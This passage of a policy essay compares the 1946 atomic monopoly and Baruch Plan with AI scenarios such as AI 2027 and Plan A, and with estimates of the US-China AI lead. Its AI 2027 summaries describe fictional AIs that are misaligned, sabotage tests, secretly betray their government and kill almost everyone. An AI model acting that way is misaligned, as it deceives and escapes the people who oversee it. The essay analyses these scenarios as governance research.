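A few prominent people argued for something like this. Groves wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, privately told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany.

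The best-known case is the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, though people still dispute what he advocated. In articles of 1945 and 1946, he argued for a world authority with a monopoly of force and thought the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. After he gave a talk at Westminster School in November 1948, newspapers reported that he wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. He said they had misreported him, and in the early 1950s he denied ever having supported a preventive war. But in 1959 he told the BBC interviewer John Freeman that he had supported one. Russell explained that the Baruch Plan had been a generous offer, that the West should have put great pressure on the Soviet Union to accept it, and that continued refusal might have made war necessary. He had expected the Soviets to give way.

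Russell's defenders can fairly say that this was a conditional threat, made in the hope of avoiding war. But Russell accepted in the interview that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. If Stalin had refused, Russell's policy would have led to the war the newspapers described.

The United States never tried either course. With nine or thirteen bombs and little idea where the important targets were, it could not have been sure of destroying the Soviet atomic programme or winning quickly. It had sent most of its army home, and Soviet troops could have advanced into western Europe. Even after a victory, someone would have had to occupy or police an enormous country to prevent the programme from restarting.

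Eberhart found that Americans also overwhelmingly rejected the idea that "we should use our army and navy" to make other countries do as they were told. The government did not feel it had to act soon either. Its analysts did not expect a Soviet bomb until about 1953, and Steury reports that the CIA consistently thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West.

The monopoly was nearly over by the time the United States had enough bombs to make the threat more serious. Public calls for preventive war grew louder in 1950, after the Soviet test and the outbreak of war in Korea. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, gave a speech in favour of starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. Truman told the country a few days later that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The Soviet government seems to have taken the danger seriously,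 since Gordin suggests it kept quiet about its first test partly for fear of an attack before it had built up a stockpile.

### Were the first years the best chance?

The main nuclear agreements all came after the American monopoly had ended. This counts against the assumption, made by many people who write about windows for control, that agreement becomes harder to reach as time passes. *The Spectator* was certain of this in June 1946, when it called the next few years "vital".

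| | Years after the first Soviet test | What it required of states that already had the bomb |
|--|--|--|
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | 8 | No disarmament; the agency promotes peaceful atomic energy and inspects plants and materials that states place under its safeguards |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 14 | To test only underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 19 | Not to help other states get the bomb, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament |
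| Baruch Plan, 1946 (never adopted) | | To hand all dangerous plants to an international authority and, in the end, dispose of all bombs |

Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argued in 2025 that there was a reason for this order. As Hatz summarises their case, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. On this view, the monopoly hindered agreement, and the best chance came after it ended.

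The history of the treaty fits this account reasonably well. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973, among them Sweden, Australia and Japan. The United States and the Soviet Union formed a tacit partnership to prevent this, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. The test ban also fits, because the two governments signed it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. The crisis frightened both leaders at once, as no event had in 1945.

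But these agreements achieved much less than the 1946 plans were meant to. None of them put a mine or an enrichment plant under international ownership, and none removed any bombs from the states that had them. The United States would have had to give up about nine bombs in 1946, but by 1967, the year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its stockpile had grown to a peak of 31,255 warheads.

The treaty was also weak at first. The Asterisk essay notes that it lacked effective verification and was due to last only 25 years. France and China stayed out, as did several countries with active weapons programmes, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling AI hardware, treats the treaty and the atomic energy agency as one of the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections, but that description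 fits the later system better than the early one.

Whether 1946 was the best chance depends on the kind of agreement. Only in 1946 did the leading atomic power officially propose to give up its whole arsenal to an international authority while that arsenal was still tiny. If such a scheme was ever possible, it was probably in the early years, though Stalin's attitude suggests the chance was small even then. The later years were plainly better for agreeing limits on testing and on the spread of weapons.

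It is also hard to tell how much mutual vulnerability contributed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then Stalin had been dead for fifteen years and satellites could do some of the inspectors' work. The controls the United States proposed in 1946 would have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but by 1968 it had thousands of warheads, and the treaty required the largest sacrifice from countries that had none. The superpowers might have wanted such a treaty even if neither had been able to destroy the other.

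## How do AI scenarios use a first demonstration to make global control possible?

The main nuclear agreements came after the American monopoly ended, but writers on AI have mostly focused on the monopoly. At first they asked what a leading state would do with its lead. The idea that a shock could make control possible for a limited time came later.

### How did 1946 enter AI writing?

By 2009, people who expected very capable AI worried mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors so quickly that humans have no time to deliberate or supervise. Some writers wanted regulation to slow this down. Others replied that competition between governments would make regulation fail, and a few of them cited the failures of nuclear nonproliferation. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) addressed this dispute and examined how software as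 capable as a skilled human differs from nuclear weapons.

In a follow-up, Shulman (2011) named three ways in which a race to an intelligence explosion might differ from the race to the bomb. A small lead in research might produce an enormous military gap, the research could cause an accidental catastrophe, and a treaty would be harder to verify and enforce. The risk of an accident gives every state a reason to want a deal, but the difficulty of verification makes one harder to reach. The military gap could make a deal more or less likely, because it would frighten the state that was behind but might tempt the leader to keep racing.

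In *What is a singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) used the word "singleton" for a world with one decision-making body at the top, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a dominant AI. He thought a singleton might be good, bad or neutral, but that a good one could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that may have no solution in a world of many independent powers.

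In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom connected this idea to the atomic monopoly. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost everything. Bostrom asked whether the first project to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals, and whether it would then form a singleton. The United States had something like this lead after 1945 but did not use it to form a singleton.

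Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes two ways the United States might have used its atomic monopoly to establish global control. One was preventive nuclear war, which Bertrand Russell supported at times and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated. The other was to build a world government around the monopoly. The essay treats the Baruch Plan as a version of this second approach, which is a loose classification because the plan's Atomic Development Authority would have governed only atomic energy.

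Bostrom treated 1946 mainly as evidence of how a leading power uses its advantage. He warned that an AI with a similar advantage might lack the scruples and uncertainty that restrain human governments. He attributed the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan to Stalin's expectation of losing every vote, but this explanation leaves out the dispute over who should disarm first.

Hatz credits the idea of a brief window to a 2017 study by Allen and Chan and to Zaidi and Dafoe. Zaidi and Dafoe say extreme proposals got serious attention between 1944 and 1951. That window opens a year before Hiroshima, so it fits poorly with a story that starts with a demonstration, though Roosevelt and Churchill's reception of Bohr suggests it was barely open at first. In 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and extended it to emerging technologies in general.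 They conceded that states would lose much of their sovereignty and that no such system exists today.

### Winning first

*Situational Awareness*, an influential essay series published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a scenario with no window for shared control. Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work of human experts, by about 2027. In his scenario, officials in Washington ignore the signs for years and then quickly become alarmed, as they did over Covid-19 in early 2020.

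Their alarm leads to a government AI project. Aschenbrenner's main historical model was the Manhattan Project. He had little faith in an early treaty, because a state that broke it could quickly gain a decisive lead. He wanted the United States and its allies to get clearly ahead first. They could then offer China a share of the benefits if it gave up the race.

This is closer to what Groves called "exclusive supremacy" than to anything Baruch proposed. The leader would make its offer when it least needed an agreement. But Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead partly for safety. He thought a country only a few months ahead could not slow down to check its systems without risking its lead.

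### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a cheap AI worker that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Everyone can see that something big is happening, but they disagree about what. In August the White House sees systems the public has not seen and realises that AI now dominates AI research.

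American diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but the US government would rather extend its lead. China is about two months behind. It has 10 percent of the world's computing power for AI, while American companies have 70 percent. Chinese officials approach the Americans about a treaty but make no progress.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause. A committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two versions at that point.

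In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November, China is three months behind. Its leader fears both misaligned AI and an American attempt to overthrow his government, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why the country should stop while it is winning, and he agrees. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

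The two countries reach an agreement in 2029, after a frightening arms build-up. They replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor that is supposed to help both nations flourish, but the misaligned AIs have designed it to serve themselves. It kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with systems whose reasoning humans can read. It loses its lead as a result, and by December the two countries are level. Their diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an inspection agency like the one for atomic energy. Both governments have been working on technology to enforce an agreement, but neither wants to seem to give in, and neither trusts the other. The talks produce nothing, and the American president later decides to try to win outright.

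AIs finally negotiate a deal in July 2028. The American AI is loyal to its makers, but the Chinese AI secretly betrays China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AIs. They do this in small steps and finish at about the same time, so that neither gains by backing out. The negotiators of 1946 never found such a timetable. Around 2030 a coup removes the Chinese government, and countries join a world government "under United Nations branding but obvious US control". The Soviet adviser Skobel'tsyn had expected the United States to control any international atomic authority in much the same way.

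Neither ending mentions 1946, although the diplomats think past nuclear treaties could be a starting point. Both endings also follow the standard plot only loosely. The leaked memo causes an international outcry, but human negotiators fail in both endings and AIs make the eventual deals.

### Plan A

The same group, the AI Futures Project, came closer to the standard plot in July 2026 with *AI 2040*. It describes Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters recommend this plan but do not predict that it will happen.

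*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) summarises the scenario. Its author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote the earlier scenario and contributed some of the writing to this one. Several "Mythos moments" convince the American government that it is losing control of events. (The name seems to refer to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.) Analysts still warn that if the United States slowed down alone, China would overtake it, so the president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* adds that anxiety about jobs also builds demand for regulation, and that governments begin with a crude stopgap deal and later develop it into a lasting system.

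The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. AI then advances at an agreed speed, reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and pauses there while huge numbers of these AIs work on making their successors safe. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan as aiming for a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries moving forward together.

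Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. The plan has no equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority.

| | First demonstration | Who sees it | Who leads, and by how much | How long the window lasts | Who proposes the deal | What enforces it | How it ends |
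|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1946 | Hiroshima | Everyone | United States, by four years | Less than a year and a half of serious effort | United States | An international owner of dangerous plants; punishments without a veto | Deadlock, then a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Rapid progress towards AGI | Officials, then the public | United States, which should extend its lead | No window; the deal follows victory | United States and its allies | American superiority | Left open |
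| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | Leaked signs that Agent-4 is misaligned | Insiders, then the public | United States, by two to three months | About two months | China, which the United States refuses; AIs in 2029 | A jointly designed AI | AI kills almost everyone |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | The same leak | Insiders, then the public | United States by two months, then level, then a small American lead | No clear window; nine months from leak to deal | The two countries' AIs | Chips that run only treaty-abiding AIs | World government under American control |
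| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Several "Mythos moments" | Governments and the public | United States, with China losing the race | A year or two | The American president | Mutual inspection; threats to destroy new data centres | Superintelligence in 2040, after a long pause |

### Would governments agree on what they had seen?

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues draw most of the drama from an ambiguous demonstration, unlike Hiroshima, which nobody had to explain to other governments. The evidence against Agent-4 is a set of anomalies, each of which could be an ordinary quirk of an AI system. Researchers and executives who have studied all of it still disagree, and the committee could vote either way.

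Plan A relies on repeated shocks. Several warnings may move a government that would have ignored one, but people can also get used to warnings. In the race ending, for example, people dismiss the critics who are right about the next danger because earlier fears about AI-made bioweapons and market crashes have not come true.

The clearest demonstration might also come too late, since an AI takeover would convince everyone but leave nobody in a position to negotiate. According to If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, governments should do more than prepare to shut down AI research later, because the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer in time. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider the related question of whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous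 period before AGI or from the race itself.

Rivals can also draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Stalin responded to Hiroshima with a crash programme to build a bomb. In *AI 2027*, both governments understand by August 2027 that a small lead in AI could become a large military advantage. The Americans decide to speed up, while the Chinese ask for a treaty. More evidence would not settle this disagreement, because each side is reacting sensibly to its own position in the race.

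Evidence about misalignment is especially hard to share. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats tell China that its AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if allowed to examine the system. Chinese leaders suspect a trick, so they agree instead to run American-designed tests on their own computers. They find nothing wrong, perhaps because the AI has sabotaged the tests. The Soviet Union, by contrast, did not need American help to see that the atomic bomb worked.

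### Why would the leader stop?

In the race ending, the leader sees no reason to stop, while in Plan A it stops because the scenario is written that way. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Alexander explains that the other countries still have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart the United States when that serves their interests.

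That is reasonable in a recommendation, but it means Plan A is not evidence that a leading state would make such an offer. Plan A puts the chance of its own scenario, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent.

Plan A gives more attention to why China would accept. The Chinese government would share many American worries and would be losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946 and still refused, but Baruch did not offer it a tie. His plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while the United States kept its bombs and much of its knowledge until late in the process. Plan A would let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier, which makes it more attractive to China but might make it hard for an American president to accept.

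Kokotajlo answers that AI is dangerous to its owner. When Rodriguez asked him about the superpowers' Non-Proliferation Treaty, he said that a leading power had restrained itself to get a deal there too. This parallel is weak, because the superpowers kept their arsenals and the treaty's main demands fell on countries without the bomb. His contrast between nuclear weapons and AI is more persuasive. American bombs were very unlikely to explode by accident and were of little use for seizing power at home. He thinks AI systems, however, would more likely than not turn on their makers under current conditions, and that a president or company could use them to end democracy.

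If an American government believed this, its bargaining position would be very different from Truman's. In the earlier illustration, the United States lost 50 units of security by disarming first and then gained 60 if the deal was completed, so it needed to think completion more than 83 percent likely. Suppose the technology also exposes the United States to accidents that would reduce its security by 30 units, half from its own systems and half from its rival's. By stopping first, the United States now loses only 35 units, because it also removes the danger from its own systems. It then gains 75 if the deal is completed, because the danger from its rival's systems is removed too. The required chance of completion falls to 47 percent.

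The result depends on the government believing in the danger. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders either don't believe in it or have persuaded themselves that they have fixed it. The original 83 percent still applies to a government that thinks its own AI is safe.

Kokotajlo now favours a different first move. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. This resembles the early concession that the United States never tried in 1946, but it has an advantage, because a halt in American bomb production would not have slowed the Soviet programme.

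### Is there time to negotiate?

Diplomats had plenty of time in 1946, and their talks failed long before the American nuclear monopoly ended. The scenarios allow far less time. In the race ending, only about two months pass between the leak and the end of human control. Real negotiations can take much longer. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, followed nine years of talks.

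Plan A leaves little time even with a willing president. Rodriguez and Cox put the decision in 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence otherwise arriving in 2030. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. A president who decided in 2028 might just have it in time, but one who waited until 2029 would probably have to start with the crude stopgap deal and trust it for a while.

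The American atomic monopoly ended in 1949 because the Soviet Union caught up. In *AI 2027*, China's progress does not rule out an agreement, since the two countries can still talk when they draw level in December 2027. The greater threat is the progress of the AIs themselves, because once they are running the negotiations, human governments may not know what they have agreed to. A longer lead over China would not solve this unless the United States used it to slow down.

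The deal also has to last, and Alexander cites recent agreements that did not. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the treaty expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to finish the hard work within a decade or two. It also estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

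A broken deal could leave the world worse off than no deal. Companies would have kept building data centres during the slowdown, so a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. For someone who thinks an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race is little worse. But if AI would otherwise have advanced slowly, with perhaps a 10 percent risk of extinction, a failed Plan A could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

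The AI Futures Project's remedy is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States and China might each hold kill switches for the other's data centres, or the United States might build its own in Mongolia while China builds in Canada. The consultants of 1946 also wanted plants spread around the world, but they expected other powers to respond to a seizure by making their own bombs. If the deal breaks down, Plan A is supposed to return everyone to roughly where they were before it. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a Plan A co-author, argues that breakdown is probably a bigger danger than a secret project, and that people underrate it.

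### Why tell it as one turning point?

Control might be more likely to come from rules and habits that build up slowly over fifteen years, but gradual change is hard to narrate, and few people would read such a story to the end. A committee vote gives the writer a scene and a way to show two futures that differ because of one decision.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they began in the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, without a particular ending in mind. They threw away many drafts. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful outcome that began from roughly the same premises. The fork therefore reflects their hopes as well as their forecasts. They also warn that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

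AI 2027 defends its scenario mainly on the grounds that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through superintelligence in concrete detail. It draws on trends, background research and expert interviews, and acknowledges that much of the result is guesswork. It is noticeably less confident about events after 2026, when AI begins to speed up its own development, and says the key advances of 2027 could plausibly come five times slower or faster. The leak, the vote and all the negotiations fall in this less certain period.

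This is a good defence of writing such a scenario. A reader who follows the American and Chinese positions month by month will notice problems that are hard to see in a general discussion of "coordination". But detail can make a story feel more likely than it is. If each of a plot's ten steps has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only an 11 percent chance of happening.

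Other forecasts describe several futures instead of one. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers five, ranging from a collapse of progress to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can test a policy against all of them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* rates its futures on six scales, including AI capability, security and international cooperation. In one future, international standards keep most systems secure while people remain involved in most tasks. Cooperation in these sets is a matter of degree and need not depend on a single vote. They are better for testing policies than a single scenario, but they offer much less detail on how two hostile governments might reach an agreement.

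The case for Plan A relies less on prediction. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. The events of 1946 partly support this view, because the American government adopted most of the consultants' plan within a year of Hiroshima, but the plan did not lead to an international agreement.

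A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement objected that by 2028, a government frightened enough to seek a deal with China might simply take over the AI companies, which voters already dislike. Truman did not face that choice because his government already owned the bombs and the plants that made them.

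## Could a lead in AI give one state what the atomic monopoly gave the United States?

For 49 months the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. No country had a comparable monopoly in AI at the end of 2026. Chinese companies were publishing models a few months behind the best American ones, and the American lead belonged to private companies. Such a lead gives the United States much less than the bomb did, unless it grows. It might grow, because AI now does some of the research that produces better AI.

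### How large is the American lead?

Evaluators usually measure the gap between Chinese and American AI by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's test scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models, in April 2026 and found a gap of about eight months, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which also cites estimates of about seven months for China as a whole.

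Other estimates of the gap range from three to nine months. A Mozilla report put it at four months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American export controls might widen the gap to nine months. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that a new Chinese model had matched an American one within 93 days, though it was still well behind the best.

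The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, put the difference in performance at only about 3 percent in October. That could be consistent with a gap of several months, because the best models often score close together near the top of a test. The gap in hacking was much wider. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that British and American government testers gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, which checks whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Hacking is closer to a military use than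 most of what benchmarks cover, so I would give this result more weight than the 3 percent figure, although it concerns one model in one field.

These comparisons cover only released models. American companies use stronger ones internally, so the real gap may be larger, although Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Over time, China has narrowed the gap from as much as five years to a few months, according to the German broadcaster DW.

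### What is a few months' lead worth?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

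If a rival follows the same path L months later, the leader's time horizon is 2^(L/3.6) times the rival's. A six-month lead makes it about 3.2 times as long, and a twelve-month lead about 10 times. With the eight-month gap that the American testers found, a leader that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would face a rival that completes half of all six-hour tasks.

Falling costs help the rival. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a rival one year behind would pay about a thirteenth of what the leader first paid for the same score.

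| Length of lead | Leader's time horizon compared with the rival's | Rival's cost for the same score, as a share of the leader's original cost |
|--|--|--|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 43 percent |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 28 percent |
| 8 months | 4.7 times | 18 percent |
| 12 months | 10 times | 8 percent |

The cost figures are rougher than they look. They measure the price of running a model, which is weak evidence of the price of developing one, and they vary widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. The leader's costs fall too, so when a rival can get last year's ability cheaply, the leader can get it just as cheaply and also has this year's.

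Neither ratio measures military power. A time horizon ten times as long does not make an army ten times as strong, or even a model ten times as useful. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that most real work is messier and that models do worse on it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with two AI companies' internal figures. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

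If benchmarks exaggerated the abilities of both countries' models by the same factor, the ratio between them would not change. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If ability at real work doubled every seven months, for instance, an eight-month lead would give a ratio of 2.2 instead of 4.7.

Equal ratios between the lengths of task that AI systems can complete need not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing scale shows how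 much better one model is than another, the way degrees Celsius show how much hotter one day is than another.

Even a perfect measure of AI ability would leave out most of what decides a war. A state has to turn a capable model into weapons or working plans, which takes factories, tests and trained people. The United States had already done this work for the atomic bomb when its monopoly began. The Soviet Union also had no atomic bombs in 1946, whereas China and Russia can both now destroy American cities. A leader in AI would have to find a way to disable their nuclear forces or defend against them, and be confident enough in it to take the risk, before it could impose its will on them as Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage requires.

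There is also no obvious moment at which a state "has" powerful AI. Before July 1945 nobody knew for certain that a bomb would work, and afterwards the United States had a weapon that could destroy a city. AI models improve by degrees, and a rival with a slightly worse model can still do most of the same things. This makes a lead harder to use as a threat, because the leader cannot easily show that it has passed a threshold that its rival has not. The exception would be a sudden jump to superintelligence.

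### Could automated research make the lead grow?

The best evidence for such a jump comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, which gave METR unusually deep access to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

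Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling may be a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The argument goes backwards from the result:

1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power. If better methods alone account for the doubling, they must be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
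2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research speeds up only with the square root of the work done. Doubling or tripling the speed takes four to nine times as much work.
3. The easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, so the figure must keep rising. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

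Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra calculates that if better AI keeps making researchers faster, and faster researchers keep making better AI, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

This would matter for a rival even if the usual measure of the gap hardly changed. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and then doubles its speed, while the rival's speed stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years' progress at the old pace and the rival has made one. The rival's newest model matches what the leader had ten months earlier, so observers would report that the gap had grown by only two months. But at its own pace, the rival would now need twenty months to reach the leader's current level.

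Secrecy would make a lead in AI harder for a rival to notice. A company can use its strongest model for research without selling it, so competitors can't test it or learn from its answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the speed-up.

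A lead in AI might not keep growing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. Researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. A doubling without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views of this bottleneck, but a shortage could appear later. Some methods may work only at a scale that nobody can yet afford.

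Faster progress at Anthropic does not necessarily mean a longer American lead either. Chinese developers can also automate research, with models only a few months older, and would start to accelerate a little later. The leader would gain a permanent advantage only if it reached something decisive during that interval. Eight months was unimportant when AI was improving slowly, but it could be enough if Cotra's extrapolation is roughly right.

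### How fast can a rival copy?

In the 1940s the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still had to find uranium and build plants. A company trying to catch up in AI can learn a good deal as a customer of a leading developer. In a method called distillation, it sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces.

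On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

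It is less clear how much of the narrowing gap distillation explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the American one supports tighter controls and the Chinese one credits Chinese engineers.

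tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part, which comes from the country's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They care about the division because it affects what would happen if American companies slowed down. A rival that mostly copies would slow down as well, since it would soon have nothing better to copy, whereas a rival with strong research of its own could overtake. Distillation therefore shortens the American lead but also makes it safer to pause, and a crackdown on it could push Chinese companies to become more independent.

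Keeping the best models private would stop distillation but not every leak. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key AI ideas would escape even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Rival teams would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time to make its systems safe.

A country that copies a model still needs computers to run it, and the American lead in computing capacity is much larger than its lead in models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These figures are for single sites, not national totals. But if AI systems do the research, a country with more computers can run more of them, even when its rival has an equally good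 model. This advantage may last longer than a few months' lead in the models themselves.

### Can a government trade away what companies own?

Truman could have ordered a halt to bomb production, but in 2026 the most valuable American AI belonged to companies that had paid for it themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

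The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what may be supplied to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had asked companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the result was licensing in practice.

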